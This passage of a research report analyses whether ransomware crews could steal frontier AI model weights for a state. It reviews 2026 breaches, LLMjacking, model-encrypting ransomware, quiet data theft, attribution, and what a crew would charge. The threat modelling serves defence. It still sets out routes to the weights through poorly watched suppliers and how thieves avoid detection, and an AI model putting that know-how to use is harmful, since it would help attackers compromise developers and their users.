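Fireworks has confirmed both thefts, but "AI-related data" is vague. It could mean test results or include models that customers had adapted for their own use. Notion, a workplace software company whose data may have been involved, used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

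Greig gives the dates of the breaches but not how Fireworks noticed them, so we can learn little from this case about how quiet the intruders were. Notion first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, 27 days after Fireworks had found the first breach, and learned four days later that intruders might have accessed its customers' data. Measuring stealth by the time between theft and disclosure would therefore overstate it, because that time includes the victim's delay in telling others.

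### Two claims against Nvidia

On 18 November a ransomware group called The Gentlemen added the chipmaker Nvidia to its leak site, with a countdown of about ten days. The listing showed Nvidia's logo, stock ticker and revenue but no files or screenshots (Matthews, 2026, *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia*). Where the group would normally describe the stolen data, it had written "DATA INFO – SOON". Nvidia replied that it was investigating an incident that might have affected a partner and had "found no indication that NVIDIA systems or networks were affected" (Ferris, 2026, *NVIDIA Probes Gentlemen Ransomware Leak-Site Claim*).

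The security company Check Point attributed 13% of the world's publicly reported ransomware attacks in October to The Gentlemen, according to Hilotin, in *Nvidia gets a 10-day 'ransomware' countdown*. But a researcher at Cybernews told Matthews's source that the group had previously exaggerated its claims, named the wrong victims and reused old data. The group also needs to attract affiliates, whom it offers up to 90% of each ransom, and naming a famous company on its leak site helps it do so even if the claim is poorly supported.

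INC Ransom, another extortion crew, made a more detailed claim on 3 December. It said it had about 650 GB of Nvidia files from projects between 2019 and 2026, and posted 25 images and the contact numbers of more than a dozen staff. Le Monde Informatique's *NVIDIA : INC Ransom revendique le vol de 650 Go de données* (2026) reports that the claimed files include chip design documents, proprietary software and projects linked to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new computing platform.

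EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026) reported on 4 December that nobody had independently verified the files and that Nvidia had not specifically addressed the claim. INC Ransom's countdown runs until about 24 December. Both claims may involve a partner's copy of Nvidia's data. They may even involve the same copy, since affiliates work with more than one ransomware brand.

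Nvidia's earlier breaches show that attackers can claim much more than the victim confirms. In May 2026 someone using the ShinyHunters name claimed to have millions of user records from GeForce NOW, Nvidia's game-streaming service. HKU's *NVIDIA confirms GeForce NOW data breach affecting Armenian users* (2026) reports that Nvidia traced the breach to a partner in Armenia and found no effect on the services it ran itself. In 2022, however, intruders did enter Nvidia's own systems. Reuters' *Nvidia says employee, company information leaked online after cyber attack* (2022) reports that the company confirmed the intruders had leaked employee credentials and some proprietary information, but said it had no evidence of ransomware.

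If INC Ransom's figure is right, the files take up about 42% as much space as Kimi K3. Thefts of this size are no longer unusual. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports another 2026 case, in which a group using the Lapsus$ name allegedly took about 4 TB, more than twice the size of Kimi K3, from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Criminals can evidently steal terabytes when a victim's network doesn't stop the transfer, so weights are hard to steal more because of the defences around them than because of their size.

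### Encrypting models instead of copying them

Researchers gave the name JadePuffer to an attacker that uses an AI agent to run ransomware attacks from start to finish. In July 2026 the attacker began using ENCFORGE, a program written to encrypt stored AI models. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the program looks for about 180 file types, including the common formats for weights and training data.

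The security company Sysdig analysed the program and linked it to JadePuffer through an extortion contact address inside it. Sysdig found no function for copying data out, and no leak site. An attack that locks a company's models is also obvious to the company, so JadePuffer doesn't need stealth once the encryption begins.

Sysdig estimates that redoing the training lost since the last backup would cost $75,000 to $500,000 per model. A victim might therefore pay a ransom for a model that no outsider would buy. An attacker who encrypts the files where they are also avoids the hardest part of weight theft, which is getting the data out, so an upload limit would not stop the attack.

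Protecting weights from theft conflicts slightly with protecting them from ransomware. RAND recommends that developers keep copies of the weights on as few systems as possible, which makes the weights harder to steal but leaves fewer spares if an attacker encrypts them. An offline backup solves that problem, but developers then have another copy to guard against theft.

JadePuffer's success is little evidence of how it would fare against a frontier developer. It got in through a flaw that the US government had listed as actively exploited 14 months earlier, and it had already attacked the same server once through that flaw.

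### Source code for $25,000

A theft from Mistral, the French AI company, provides the clearest evidence of what stolen AI secrets sell for on the open criminal market. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP offered nearly 450 of Mistral's code repositories for $25,000 and threatened to publish them if they did not sell, according to ForkLog. Mistral confirmed that intruders had compromised its code-management system. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) adds that the company found no effect on its core systems or user data.

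A less reliable, machine-written summary by PixelMind AI reports that Mistral said its production weights were not in the sale. It also says that the same campaign reached two OpenAI employees' computers. A developer that follows RAND's advice keeps no weights on staff computers.

The asking price is about a fortieth of the average ransom Coveware reported for the third quarter. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so its code may be worth less than a closed developer's. But the low price also suggests that TeamPCP didn't know a rich buyer. A criminal who steals something specialised before finding a buyer has to accept what forum members will pay, and most of them can't do much with an AI company's code.

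| Case | Confirmed | Claimed only by the criminals | First public sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, October | Secrets, billing data, datasets, other AI-related data | – | Company notices |
| Nvidia, The Gentlemen | Nvidia is investigating a possible incident at a partner | A breach of Nvidia | Leak site |
| Nvidia, INC Ransom | – | 650 GB of files, including chip designs | Leak site |
| JadePuffer, July | Encryption of files on one system | – | Sysdig's research |
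| Mistral, May | Compromise of the code-management system | Nearly 450 repositories | Forum sale |

### Selling access to a model

Criminals also profit from frontier models without stealing weights. They steal the login or digital key a company uses to reach a model, then sell that access to others while the company gets the bill. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, and Fireworks described its own breaches as part of a wider wave of these attacks.

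According to Greig's summary of findings by Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant, some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some reached $1 million before they cut off the access. The criminals are becoming more specialised, as in ransomware, with some groups breaking in and passing the access to others who resell it. SecurityBrief US reports that Google found a sharp rise in demand for stolen Gemini and Claude accounts, with average prices more than doubling in 2026.

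Criminals earn less from hijacked use than the victim is charged for it. If resellers charge a fifth of the official price (a hypothetical figure), then $1 million of use, hijacked with a key short enough to fit in a text message, brings in $200,000. By Coveware's figures, the average extortion incident brings in about the same amount, counting the many victims who don't pay.

Stolen weights would be a much less convenient product than a hijacked account. Someone has to get terabytes out of a guarded network and then find hardware with enough memory to hold the model, and the copy starts to go out of date immediately. A hijacked account requires no such transfer or hardware, and its user gets each new version when the developer releases it.

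Stealing the weights does have an advantage, because the developer can't cut off or monitor the copy. That matters to somebody who wants to use a model heavily and in secret for years. It matters much less to a reseller whose customers mostly want cheap access and can move to another stolen account when the first stops working. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards to use for hacking can also download an open one.

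Resale is also conspicuous. Google and Mandiant point out that the charges can jump within hours, so a company that watches its bill should notice quickly. The trade still works because thieves can always find more keys to steal.

### Why no closed weights have surfaced

In April, outsiders used Claude Mythos but never reached its weights. Some headlines about the incident came close to reporting a theft, such as *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* (Davies, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, the outsiders drew on information from the Mercor breach.

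The absence of a public case is fairly good evidence that ordinary extortion crews haven't stolen the weights of an unreleased model. Those weights would be the most impressive thing a crew had ever posted on a leak site, and a group that lists Nvidia as a victim without showing any files would be unlikely to keep them secret. A crew might stay silent during a negotiation, or permanently if the developer paid. But ransom talks usually last weeks, and crews that take payment don't reliably keep their promises.

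The same argument doesn't apply to a crew with a private buyer, which would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Companies can keep quiet too. In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the company told its staff and board that spring, but the public learned of it from the press only the following year. There is no sign that the intruder reached any weights. A developer that lost weights today would face more pressure to disclose the theft, and newer laws require large developers to report serious incidents, but disclosure could plausibly still take months.

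The leaks of Meta's weights in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024 did not require breaking into either company. Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers, when many people already had legitimate copies. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed copy that apparently came from an early customer.

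Neither leaker seems to have wanted money, and both copies became public almost immediately. Developers now guard their best models more closely than Meta guarded LLaMA. Neither case is evidence of whether a criminal could take weights from inside a developer.

### Why the Oracle thefts stayed quiet

The CL0P campaign against Oracle's E-Business Suite is the best example of criminals keeping quiet on purpose. It stayed hidden from August 2025 until the extortion emails in late September. Its relevance to model weights depends on whether the thefts stayed hidden because the attackers were skilled or because the victims weren't looking.

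Some of it was skill. The criminals must have found or bought the previously unknown flaw they used, and they were patient enough to delay their demands. Most affiliates don't have access to such a flaw and lack the patience to wait.

But the attackers weren't especially careful to avoid being recognized. Mandiant attributed the campaign to a suspected cluster of the criminal group FIN11, partly because of the downloader used, a small program that fetches other malware. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant saw that downloader more often than any other malware in its 2025 investigations. Once one Oracle customer had identified it, the others knew what to search for. The BRICKSTORM spies avoided this problem by using different malware for each victim.

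The number of victims is informative as well. If each of *N* victims has the same independent chance *p* of noticing the theft and raising a public alarm, then:

chance that nobody raises the alarm = (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 50 victims (an illustrative number), *p* must be about 1.4% for there to be an even chance that all of them stay silent. If *p* is 10%, that chance is only 0.5%. So either the criminals were extremely hard to notice at every company, or the victims were not independent.

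The second explanation is more likely. Every victim ran the same software with the same unknown flaw, and no fix existed yet. If their security teams also watched laptops more closely than business servers, as many do, that shared gap in monitoring would explain why most of them reported nothing. Some victims may also have noticed something odd and dealt with it privately.

Attackers also used this method on software other than Oracle's. Help Net Security reports that the three flaws attackers exploited most in Mandiant's 2025 cases were zero-days in internet-facing business software. Besides the Oracle flaw, criminals exploited at least one of the other two. On average, exploitation began an estimated seven days before a fix was available, compared with 63 days after it in 2018. During that week or more, even a diligent company has no warning of what to look for.

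A single unknown flaw would hide only one step of a weight theft, because the thief would have to get past several systems.

### Dropping the encryption

Crews have also been encrypting less. According to Datacentre Solutions' *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026*, the share of extortion cases involving encryption fell from 92% to 78%, so the share without it nearly tripled, from 8% to 22%.

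Datacentre Solutions describes these thefts as fast and discreet. They are less disruptive, since the victim's computers keep working. But Unit 42 counts extortion cases, in which the criminals eventually contact the victim. Its figures therefore show that more crews can carry out an attack without disabling the victim's computers, but not that more crews can remain hidden.

The change makes commercial sense because better backups have made encryption less effective, and stealing data without encrypting it takes less work. Crews can also steal from cloud services, where they have no servers to encrypt. In the first half of 2025, for example, callers persuaded employees to hand over their logins or approve a fake version of a business application. Help Net Security reports that the victims later received extortion notes under the ShinyHunters name. Much of that theft would have looked to the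 cloud provider like an authorised application reading data.

Criminal crews that steal data without encrypting it still gain experience that would be useful for stealing weights. They practice finding data and moving it out, and they don't have to unlearn the habit of locking everything at the end. They get much less practice at staying in a network for a month, because they aim to copy the data and send the demand quickly.

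### Thefts with no known author

Of the 661 cases Sophos studied, 84 (12.71%) involved data theft without successful encryption, the highest share since Sophos began these reports in 2021. The perpetrator was unknown in about 71 of those 84 cases (84%).

Sophos knew about all 71 thefts, so none of them went unnoticed in the end. The thieves remained anonymous, which is much easier than avoiding detection.

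Even a clumsy theft would probably stay anonymous if it involved no encryption, because the encrypting program and the ransom note are usually the best clues to which ransomware brand was involved. Both clues are missing when a crew never encrypts anything and the victim doesn't show its investigators a ransom note.

The number of possible culprits has grown too. Sophos saw 51 ransomware brands in its cases, 24 of them new, and the highest number of active groups since the reports began. Affiliates keep their habits when they switch brands, so even a good set of clues may fit several groups. Missing logs make the problem worse, because an intruder who took no precautions looks the same as a careful one if the firewall deleted its records after a week.

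Even if a developer eventually discovers that its model weights were stolen, a state client may still want to keep it from learning who took them. According to Sophos's figures, criminals often avoid being identified.

### Skill or poor monitoring

A quiet theft is stronger evidence of the thief's stealth when the victim was watching closely. The figures here are invented to illustrate how large the difference can be.

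| | Poorly monitored victim | Closely monitored victim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careful crew goes unnoticed | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that a careless crew goes unnoticed | 80% | 10% |
| How much a quiet theft favours "careful" | 1.1 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

Suppose one crew in ten is careful. A quiet theft from a poorly monitored company raises the chance that a careful crew did it from 10% to only 11%, while a quiet theft from a closely monitored company raises it to 40%.

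Most of the known quiet thefts look more like the first column. Many of Sophos's clients were small firms without proper multifactor authentication or lasting logs. The Oracle victims included larger organisations, but they had little chance of seeing the attack on the affected system. These cases show that criminals are willing to steal quietly, but they are weak evidence that criminals could do so at an AI developer that measured every byte leaving the systems that hold its weights.

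The second column provides very little evidence in either direction. The 2026 thefts from AI companies don't help, because published accounts rarely include how long the intruders were inside or how they were detected. Nobody knows how often crews have tried to reach a frontier developer's weights, so it is unclear whether defenders have stopped them or they have hardly tried.

Criminal groups seem to be good at finding places that nobody is watching. The second Fireworks breach came through a cloud provider, and the GeForce NOW breach happened at a regional partner. Lapsus$ chose Mercor deliberately but got in through a software tool that TeamPCP had already compromised.

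A crew hired to steal a particular model can't switch to a different developer, but it can look for a less watchful company among the developer's suppliers and customers. Breaching most of them would yield only credentials, documents or a way into the developer's office network, and the crew would still have to get from there to the weights like any other intruder. Breaching a cloud provider or customer that runs its own copy of the weights may yield the whole model, and the developer's upload limits and alarms wouldn't cover that copy.

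## What a state client would need, and what a crew could deliver

An extortion crew needs to steal only enough data to worry its victim, but a state client would want a complete and intact copy of the weights, the code to run them, and secrecy at least until the copying is finished. It would probably also want deniability, exclusive possession and safe delivery. Crews have practice at some of these things and a poor record on others, and the client could check only some of them itself.

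### What the client would be buying

Extortion gives a crew little practice at making complete copies, because the ransom doesn't depend on having every file. A state client could test its copy by running the model, but it would have to trust the crew that no other copy exists. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from Coveware's parent company Veeam, describes a similar problem for victims. A victim who pays for a decryption key can try it immediately, but one who pays for the deletion of stolen data gets only a promise.

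Checking the weights before paying is harder for the client. The crew could let the client send questions to the model, but if the model is already sold to the public, the crew could fake the demonstration by passing the questions to a hijacked account. Faking an unreleased model, the kind most worth stealing, would be much harder.

The code is probably the easiest part. The thief mainly needs it for the architecture, which RAND considers harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many employees need to know. Crews already steal source code, as TeamPCP did from Mistral. The state would have to supply the hardware.

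Some clients might even prefer the code to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights are useful immediately but give the thief only one model, while a better training method can improve every model the thief builds later. A crew lacks the chips, data and engineers to use such a method, but it could sell the method to a state that has them. Code and research notes are also small enough to stay under any upload limit. A client with a large AI programme of its own might therefore be content with a quick, untidy theft of only the code and notes.

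Hiring criminals puts some distance between a state and the theft, but crews are bad at keeping secrets. In 2026 the internal chats of an extortion crew called the Silent Ransom Group leaked, and Coveware reports that the leaked chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents private. A similar leak could expose a client, unless the client had dealt with the crew under a false identity.

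A crew seems even less able to deliver exclusive possession. When police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found data that the group had promised to delete. Coveware also reports that a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market-intelligence company, in June 2026. Somebody reportedly paid for the records to be deleted, but a second group turned out to have samples of them. Icarus had apparently been hacked itself. In a ransomware franchise, the brand's owners, the affiliate and the broker may each have a copy of the data. Veeam concludes that no payment has ever produced deletion that anyone could verify. After selling a set of weights, a crew could sell it again at almost no cost.

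The same cases are relevant to delivery, because stolen files may sit on the crew's servers until the client collects them, and police or rival criminals could reach them first. Crews can also disappear. Coveware recalls one that stopped replying for several weeks in early 2020 and later said a virus had sickened the whole team.

| Requirement | What crews' record suggests | Can the client check? |
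|---|---|---|
| Complete, intact copy | Little practice | Yes, by running the model |
| Code to run it | Good | Yes |
| Secrecy until the copy is finished | Good for hours, doubtful for weeks | Only partly |
| Deniability | Mixed | No |
| Exclusive possession | Poor | No |
| Safe delivery | Uncertain | Only when the files arrive |

These ratings are judgements, and a small, disciplined crew could do better than the franchises behind most of the evidence.

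### After the last byte

A thief copying model weights has to stay hidden until the copying is finished, if defenders can interrupt it. The thief may not have to stay hidden afterwards, since the developer can't get the copy back.

A fast, conspicuous theft could satisfy a client that wants to use the model intensively for a few weeks, one that mainly wants to study how the model works, or one that is already under heavy sanctions and has little more to lose. An ordinary crew's few hours of secrecy would be enough for any of these clients if no upload limit slowed the transfer.

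Other clients would have good reasons to want the theft kept secret. A developer that knows about the theft can take countermeasures. If the client wanted the model to find software flaws, the developer could run the same model, find many of the same flaws and get them fixed. Governments could also tighten controls on the chips the client needs to run its copy.

Sanctions are another risk, for criminals as well as states. The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) reports in *Evil Corp* (2024) that a Moscow crime group gave up its main malware after American sanctions and indictments in December 2019. Its members abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements, and the group's influence has dwindled since. A crew might therefore want lasting secrecy as much as its client does.

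The strongest reason may be the next model. If each model is worth *V* to the client, and undetected access gives it a chance *r* of getting each successor as well, then:

expected value of the access = *V* + *rV* + *r*²*V* + … = *V* ÷ (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 50%, staying undetected doubles the value of the first theft, and at 80% it multiplies it by five. The formula assumes that every model is worth the same and that the chance never changes, and these assumptions overstate the thief's gain. But frontier models go out of date quickly, so a client that wanted to keep up would need another one within a year or so.

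The Yahoo intrusion supports both sides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, which summarises a 2017 indictment, the intruders copied user data in late 2014 and kept their access until September 2016. They were still using the stolen information in December 2016, so it remained useful after they lost access. But they had already had access for nearly two years before losing it.

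A client may care more about hiding its own role than about hiding the theft. If the developer blamed ordinary criminals, it would still take countermeasures, but nobody would sanction the client. A crew can hide the client's role more easily than it can hide the whole theft.

Lasting silence is also expensive to buy from an extortionist. A crew with a copy of the weights could take the client's money and then threaten the developer. According to the NCA, one victim of an Evil Corp attack paid a $40 million ransom, the largest known at the time. If a crew thought it had a 20% chance of a payment that size, breaking its silence would have an expected value of $8 million, an incentive that a state's own officers don't have.

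### Three ways to divide the work

A state could hire a crew for the whole theft, buy only the way in, or use criminals for a few supporting jobs.

| | Crew does everything | Crew supplies access | Crew supplies credentials, an insider or cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who copies the weights | Crew | State team | State team |
| Who has to stay hidden | Crew | Mostly the state team | Mostly the state team |
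| Could the crew easily keep a copy? | Yes | No | No |
| What the crew could reveal | The theft, and perhaps the client | A sale of access | One small job |
| Closest category of attacker | OC3, or higher with state help | OC4 | OC4 |

If the crew does everything, the theft depends on the abilities we have least evidence that crews possess, such as staying unnoticed for weeks in a closely watched network. The client also has to trust the crew with the weights, which are all it wants. The client could give the crew undisclosed software flaws or warnings about investigations, but the more help it gives, the harder its involvement is to deny.

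A state client could buy access from a crew and have its own team do the slower work of stealing the weights. Crews are good at getting into office networks but lack experience with what comes after. Criminals already hand access to one another, often within seconds, as Kutscher found. The crew would never touch the weights, which largely solves the problems of exclusive possession and delivery, and it wouldn't need to know who the buyer was.

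The main danger for the state client is that the crew could also sell the access to someone else. If that buyer started encrypting servers, it would bring investigators into the network where the state team was hiding. The state team would still have to get from the office network to the weights.

It is unclear how often states buy access from criminals. Cisco Talos' *State sponsored threats different objectives similar access paths* judges it likely that criminals have sometimes collected information they could sell to spies, but that assessment does not document a sale.

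States can also get access from hacking groups aligned with them. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* describes two China-aligned groups, Earth Estries and Earth Naga, sharing access to networks they had broken into with other specialised units. This also made it harder for investigators to work out who was responsible. A state with several hacking groups can therefore hand off access quickly, and partly obscure who is to blame, without involving criminals.

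Criminals have experience trying to recruit insiders, which would be useful for smaller jobs. Veeam reports that in 2025 a member of the Medusa ransomware gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a ransom, and later 25%, for access through his work computer. The employee was a cybersecurity reporter and published the story, so the case also shows the risk of approaching strangers.

The Silent Ransom Group has gone further and sent people into law firms, where they posed as IT staff, persuaded employees to let them use a computer, and copied files directly. RAND's experts rated crews well behind states at getting past a building's access controls, so this suggests that some crews are improving. But a law firm is much easier to get into than a data centre.

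A crew can also serve as cover for a state, which may not need the crew's cooperation. Machine Herald (2026) summarises a report by the security company Rapid7 on an intrusion that looked like the work of the Chaos ransomware group. The intruders demanded money but encrypted no files. Rapid7 concluded with moderate confidence that they belonged to MuddyWater, a group affiliated with Iran's intelligence ministry, and that they wanted information and long-term access. If Rapid7 is right, the state used only Chaos's name.

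A false ransom note would suit a client that wanted to hide its role and didn't mind the developer knowing about the theft, but it would be useless to one that hoped to return undetected to steal the next model.

### Who did the patient work

The Yahoo case is the closest public example of a criminal doing almost everything for a state. The indictment alleges that two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, directed and paid Alexsey Belan, a criminal already on the FBI's most-wanted list. Belan broke into Yahoo, copied at least part of its user database, and got into its account management tool. The officers and Belan then used both to find accounts that interested them and to forge the cookies that keep a browser logged in. They entered at least 6,500 accounts this way.

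Belan did much of the patient work, and prosecutors say he installed code to keep his access to the network. The FSB protected him. Instead of arresting him on an international notice, its officers gave him information about how the FSB investigated hackers, which would have helped him avoid detection.

He also wasn't especially discreet. While working for the FSB, he allegedly searched users' mail for gift cards and credit card numbers, redirected search traffic to earn commissions, and stole contacts from more than 30 million accounts for a spam campaign. Any of these schemes could have exposed the spying. Weak monitoring, as well as his skill, probably helps explain why Yahoo failed to remove him for so long.

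The operation differed greatly from weight theft. Assuming a kilobyte per account, data on 500 million accounts would take up 0.5 TB, about a third of the size of Kimi K3. Part of the database was enough to be useful, whereas part of a model might not be. The operation was deniable for less than three years before prosecutors named both officers in March 2017.

The FSB officers used a second criminal, Karim Baratov, to get into more than 80 accounts at other email providers, and paid him for each password. This work didn't require patience or access to Yahoo. Baratov later pleaded guilty, while the account of Belan's role rests on the indictment.

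Evil Corp had a longer relationship with the Russian state. The NCA reports that before 2019, Russian intelligence services tasked the group with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. Its leader, Maksim Yakubets, handled contacts with the services, and his father-in-law, a former FSB officer, protected senior members after the 2019 sanctions. The case is good evidence that states give crews such work, but it is hard to judge from it how well crews do the work, because the NCA doesn't describe what the group stole or how long it stayed in any network.

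The group's structure may be more informative. Evil Corp included Yakubets's father, brother and cousins, and he was careful about which members knew about which parts of the business. A closed group like this should be much better at protecting a client than a franchise that recruits affiliates on forums. But Yakubets fell out with Igor Turashev, another key member, in 2019, and the group split.

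In the Iranian case, access moved in the opposite direction. FBI, CISA and DC3's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024) describes a team with links to the Iranian state that broke into networks and worked with ransomware affiliates for a share of the ransom. The team offered the affiliates full control of some victims' networks, helped lock those networks, and advised on the extortion, but hid its location from the affiliates.

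The FBI believes the Iranian government probably hadn't approved this business, because the team worried about officials monitoring its cryptocurrency. The same team separately stole technical data that the government would want. The state-linked hackers got in and kept the access, and the criminals helped turn it into money. A state client buying access to an AI developer would instead need the criminals to get in and keep the access. The case still shows that state-linked hackers and criminals can work together without the criminals knowing whom they are dealing with.

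| Case | Who got in | Who did the patient work |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2014–2016 | Belan, a criminal | Mostly Belan, under FSB protection |
| Evil Corp, before 2019 | The crew, on Russian orders | Not public |
| Iranian access sales, to 2024 | State-linked team | State-linked team |
| Chaos branding, 2026 | Probably a state group | Probably a state group |

None of the cases from 2025 or 2026 described here confirms that a state hired a crew to quietly steal something large. The best precedent is therefore still the Yahoo breach, in which one unusually able criminal had a state's protection and the victim monitored its systems poorly.

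### What a crew would charge

A crew that spends months on one developer gives up the ransoms it could have earned elsewhere. If the client pays only on delivery, the crew also has to allow for the chance of getting nothing. It breaks even when:

minimum price = *J* × *r* × *A* ÷ *s*

Here *J* is the number of ransom jobs the crew gives up, *r* the share of victims who pay, *A* the average payment, and *s* the chance that the theft succeeds.

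In the Coveware figures used earlier for the third quarter of 2026, *r* is about 20% and *A* is $1,025,278. Suppose the theft takes six months and has a 25% chance of success, and the crew would otherwise carry out two jobs a month. The 12 jobs it gave up would have earned about $2.5 million, so the minimum price is about $9.8 million.

| Payment figures | Share who pay | Average payment | 12 jobs | Price at 25% success |
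|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | 20% | $1,025,278 | $2.5 million | $9.8 million |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | 19% | $1,880,612 | $4.3 million | $17.2 million |
| GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026 | 21% | $321,000 | $0.8 million | $3.2 million |

*Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports the figures in the last row, which come from the security company GuidePoint. GuidePoint handled only 29 negotiations in the quarter, and about six of those clients paid. A few very large payments by law firms pushed up Coveware's second-quarter average, while the median payment that quarter was only $150,000.

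The 48% payment rate from Sophos's survey, combined with Coveware's third-quarter average, would raise the price to about $24 million. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports a median payment of nearly $60,000 in 2025 and a payment rate of 28.8%, both from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Those figures would lower the price to $0.8 million, but a median is a poor guide to a crew's income when a few large payments make up much of the total.

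All these estimates leave out jobs that fail before the crew can make a demand, and the money an affiliate pays to the brand, so an ordinary crew might accept less. An elite crew would want much more. The NCA says Evil Corp extorted $300 million over at least ten years, or up to $30 million a year. Six months of that income is up to $15 million, and to match it at a 25% chance of success, the payment would have to be up to $60 million.

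The price depends as much on the crew's chance of success as on its earnings. With the first row's figures, the price is $4.9 million at 50%, $25 million at 10% and $49 million at 5%. A developer that halves the crew's chance of success therefore doubles the price. But even $49 million is less than the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, so a rich client might still consider it a bargain.

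Stealth affects the price in the same way. In the earlier five-step example, a crew with a 70% chance of succeeding at each step had a 17% chance of reaching the weights. If it then needed 30 days to copy them and was as hard to find as a typical spy, its overall chance would be about 14% and its price about $17 million. A typical intruder in Sophos's cases has about a 2% chance of lasting 30 days. A crew with that level of stealth would have an overall chance of about 0.34%. Even if it lost only one ransom job, worth about $205,000 on average, before defenders caught it, it would need about $60 million to break even.

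### A crew or the state's own team

RAND's OC3 category covers ten professionals working for several months on a budget of up to $1 million. By Coveware's third-quarter figures, that is less than a crew would earn in ransoms from 12 jobs, even if the theft were certain to succeed. By GuidePoint's figures, it would make up for those ransoms only if the chance of success were at least about 80%.

RAND's budget figure, however, is what the attackers can spend on the operation, while the price is what would persuade them to do it. A client that paid $9.8 million would still get about ten people with OC3 resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define OC4 as allowing 100 people to work for a year, using the state's infrastructure, for nearly the same amount.

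A state's extra cost may be much lower than that. RAND notes that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more operation costs them far less than starting from nothing. But a state pays its own team even when the team fails. If the team had a 50% chance of success (another assumption), its cost per successful theft would be lower than the crew's $9.8 million as long as the operation cost less than about $4.9 million. Above that, the crew would be cheaper per successful theft but less likely to get the model at all.

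Buying only access would be far cheaper. A crew that already had a way into the developer would give up one extortion attempt, again worth about $205,000, and the client would pay for access that already existed. The crew might demand more if it recognised what the network was worth, but the price is unlikely to stop a state that can do the rest itself.

Crews may also become cheaper to hire as extortion pays less. Over the seven years that Veeam charts, the annual average share of Coveware's clients who paid fell from about 77% to 24%. If clients still paid at the earlier rate and the average payment were the same, the minimum price would be $38 million instead of $9.8 million. In *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026), Coveware expects that crews may look for ways to make money from access besides extortion, and that some will return to encryption.

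Some states can offer protection instead of money. The FSB could protect Belan from extradition while spending almost nothing, and Evil Corp's leaders depended on official tolerance to keep operating. A crew in that position might accept far less than the break-even price, or have no real choice. But the states best able to shelter crews tend to have capable hackers of their own. The client most likely to pay the full price is a government with money and chips but no strong hacking service and no crews under its protection. RAND places many of the world's intelligence agencies in OC4, so there may be few such governments.
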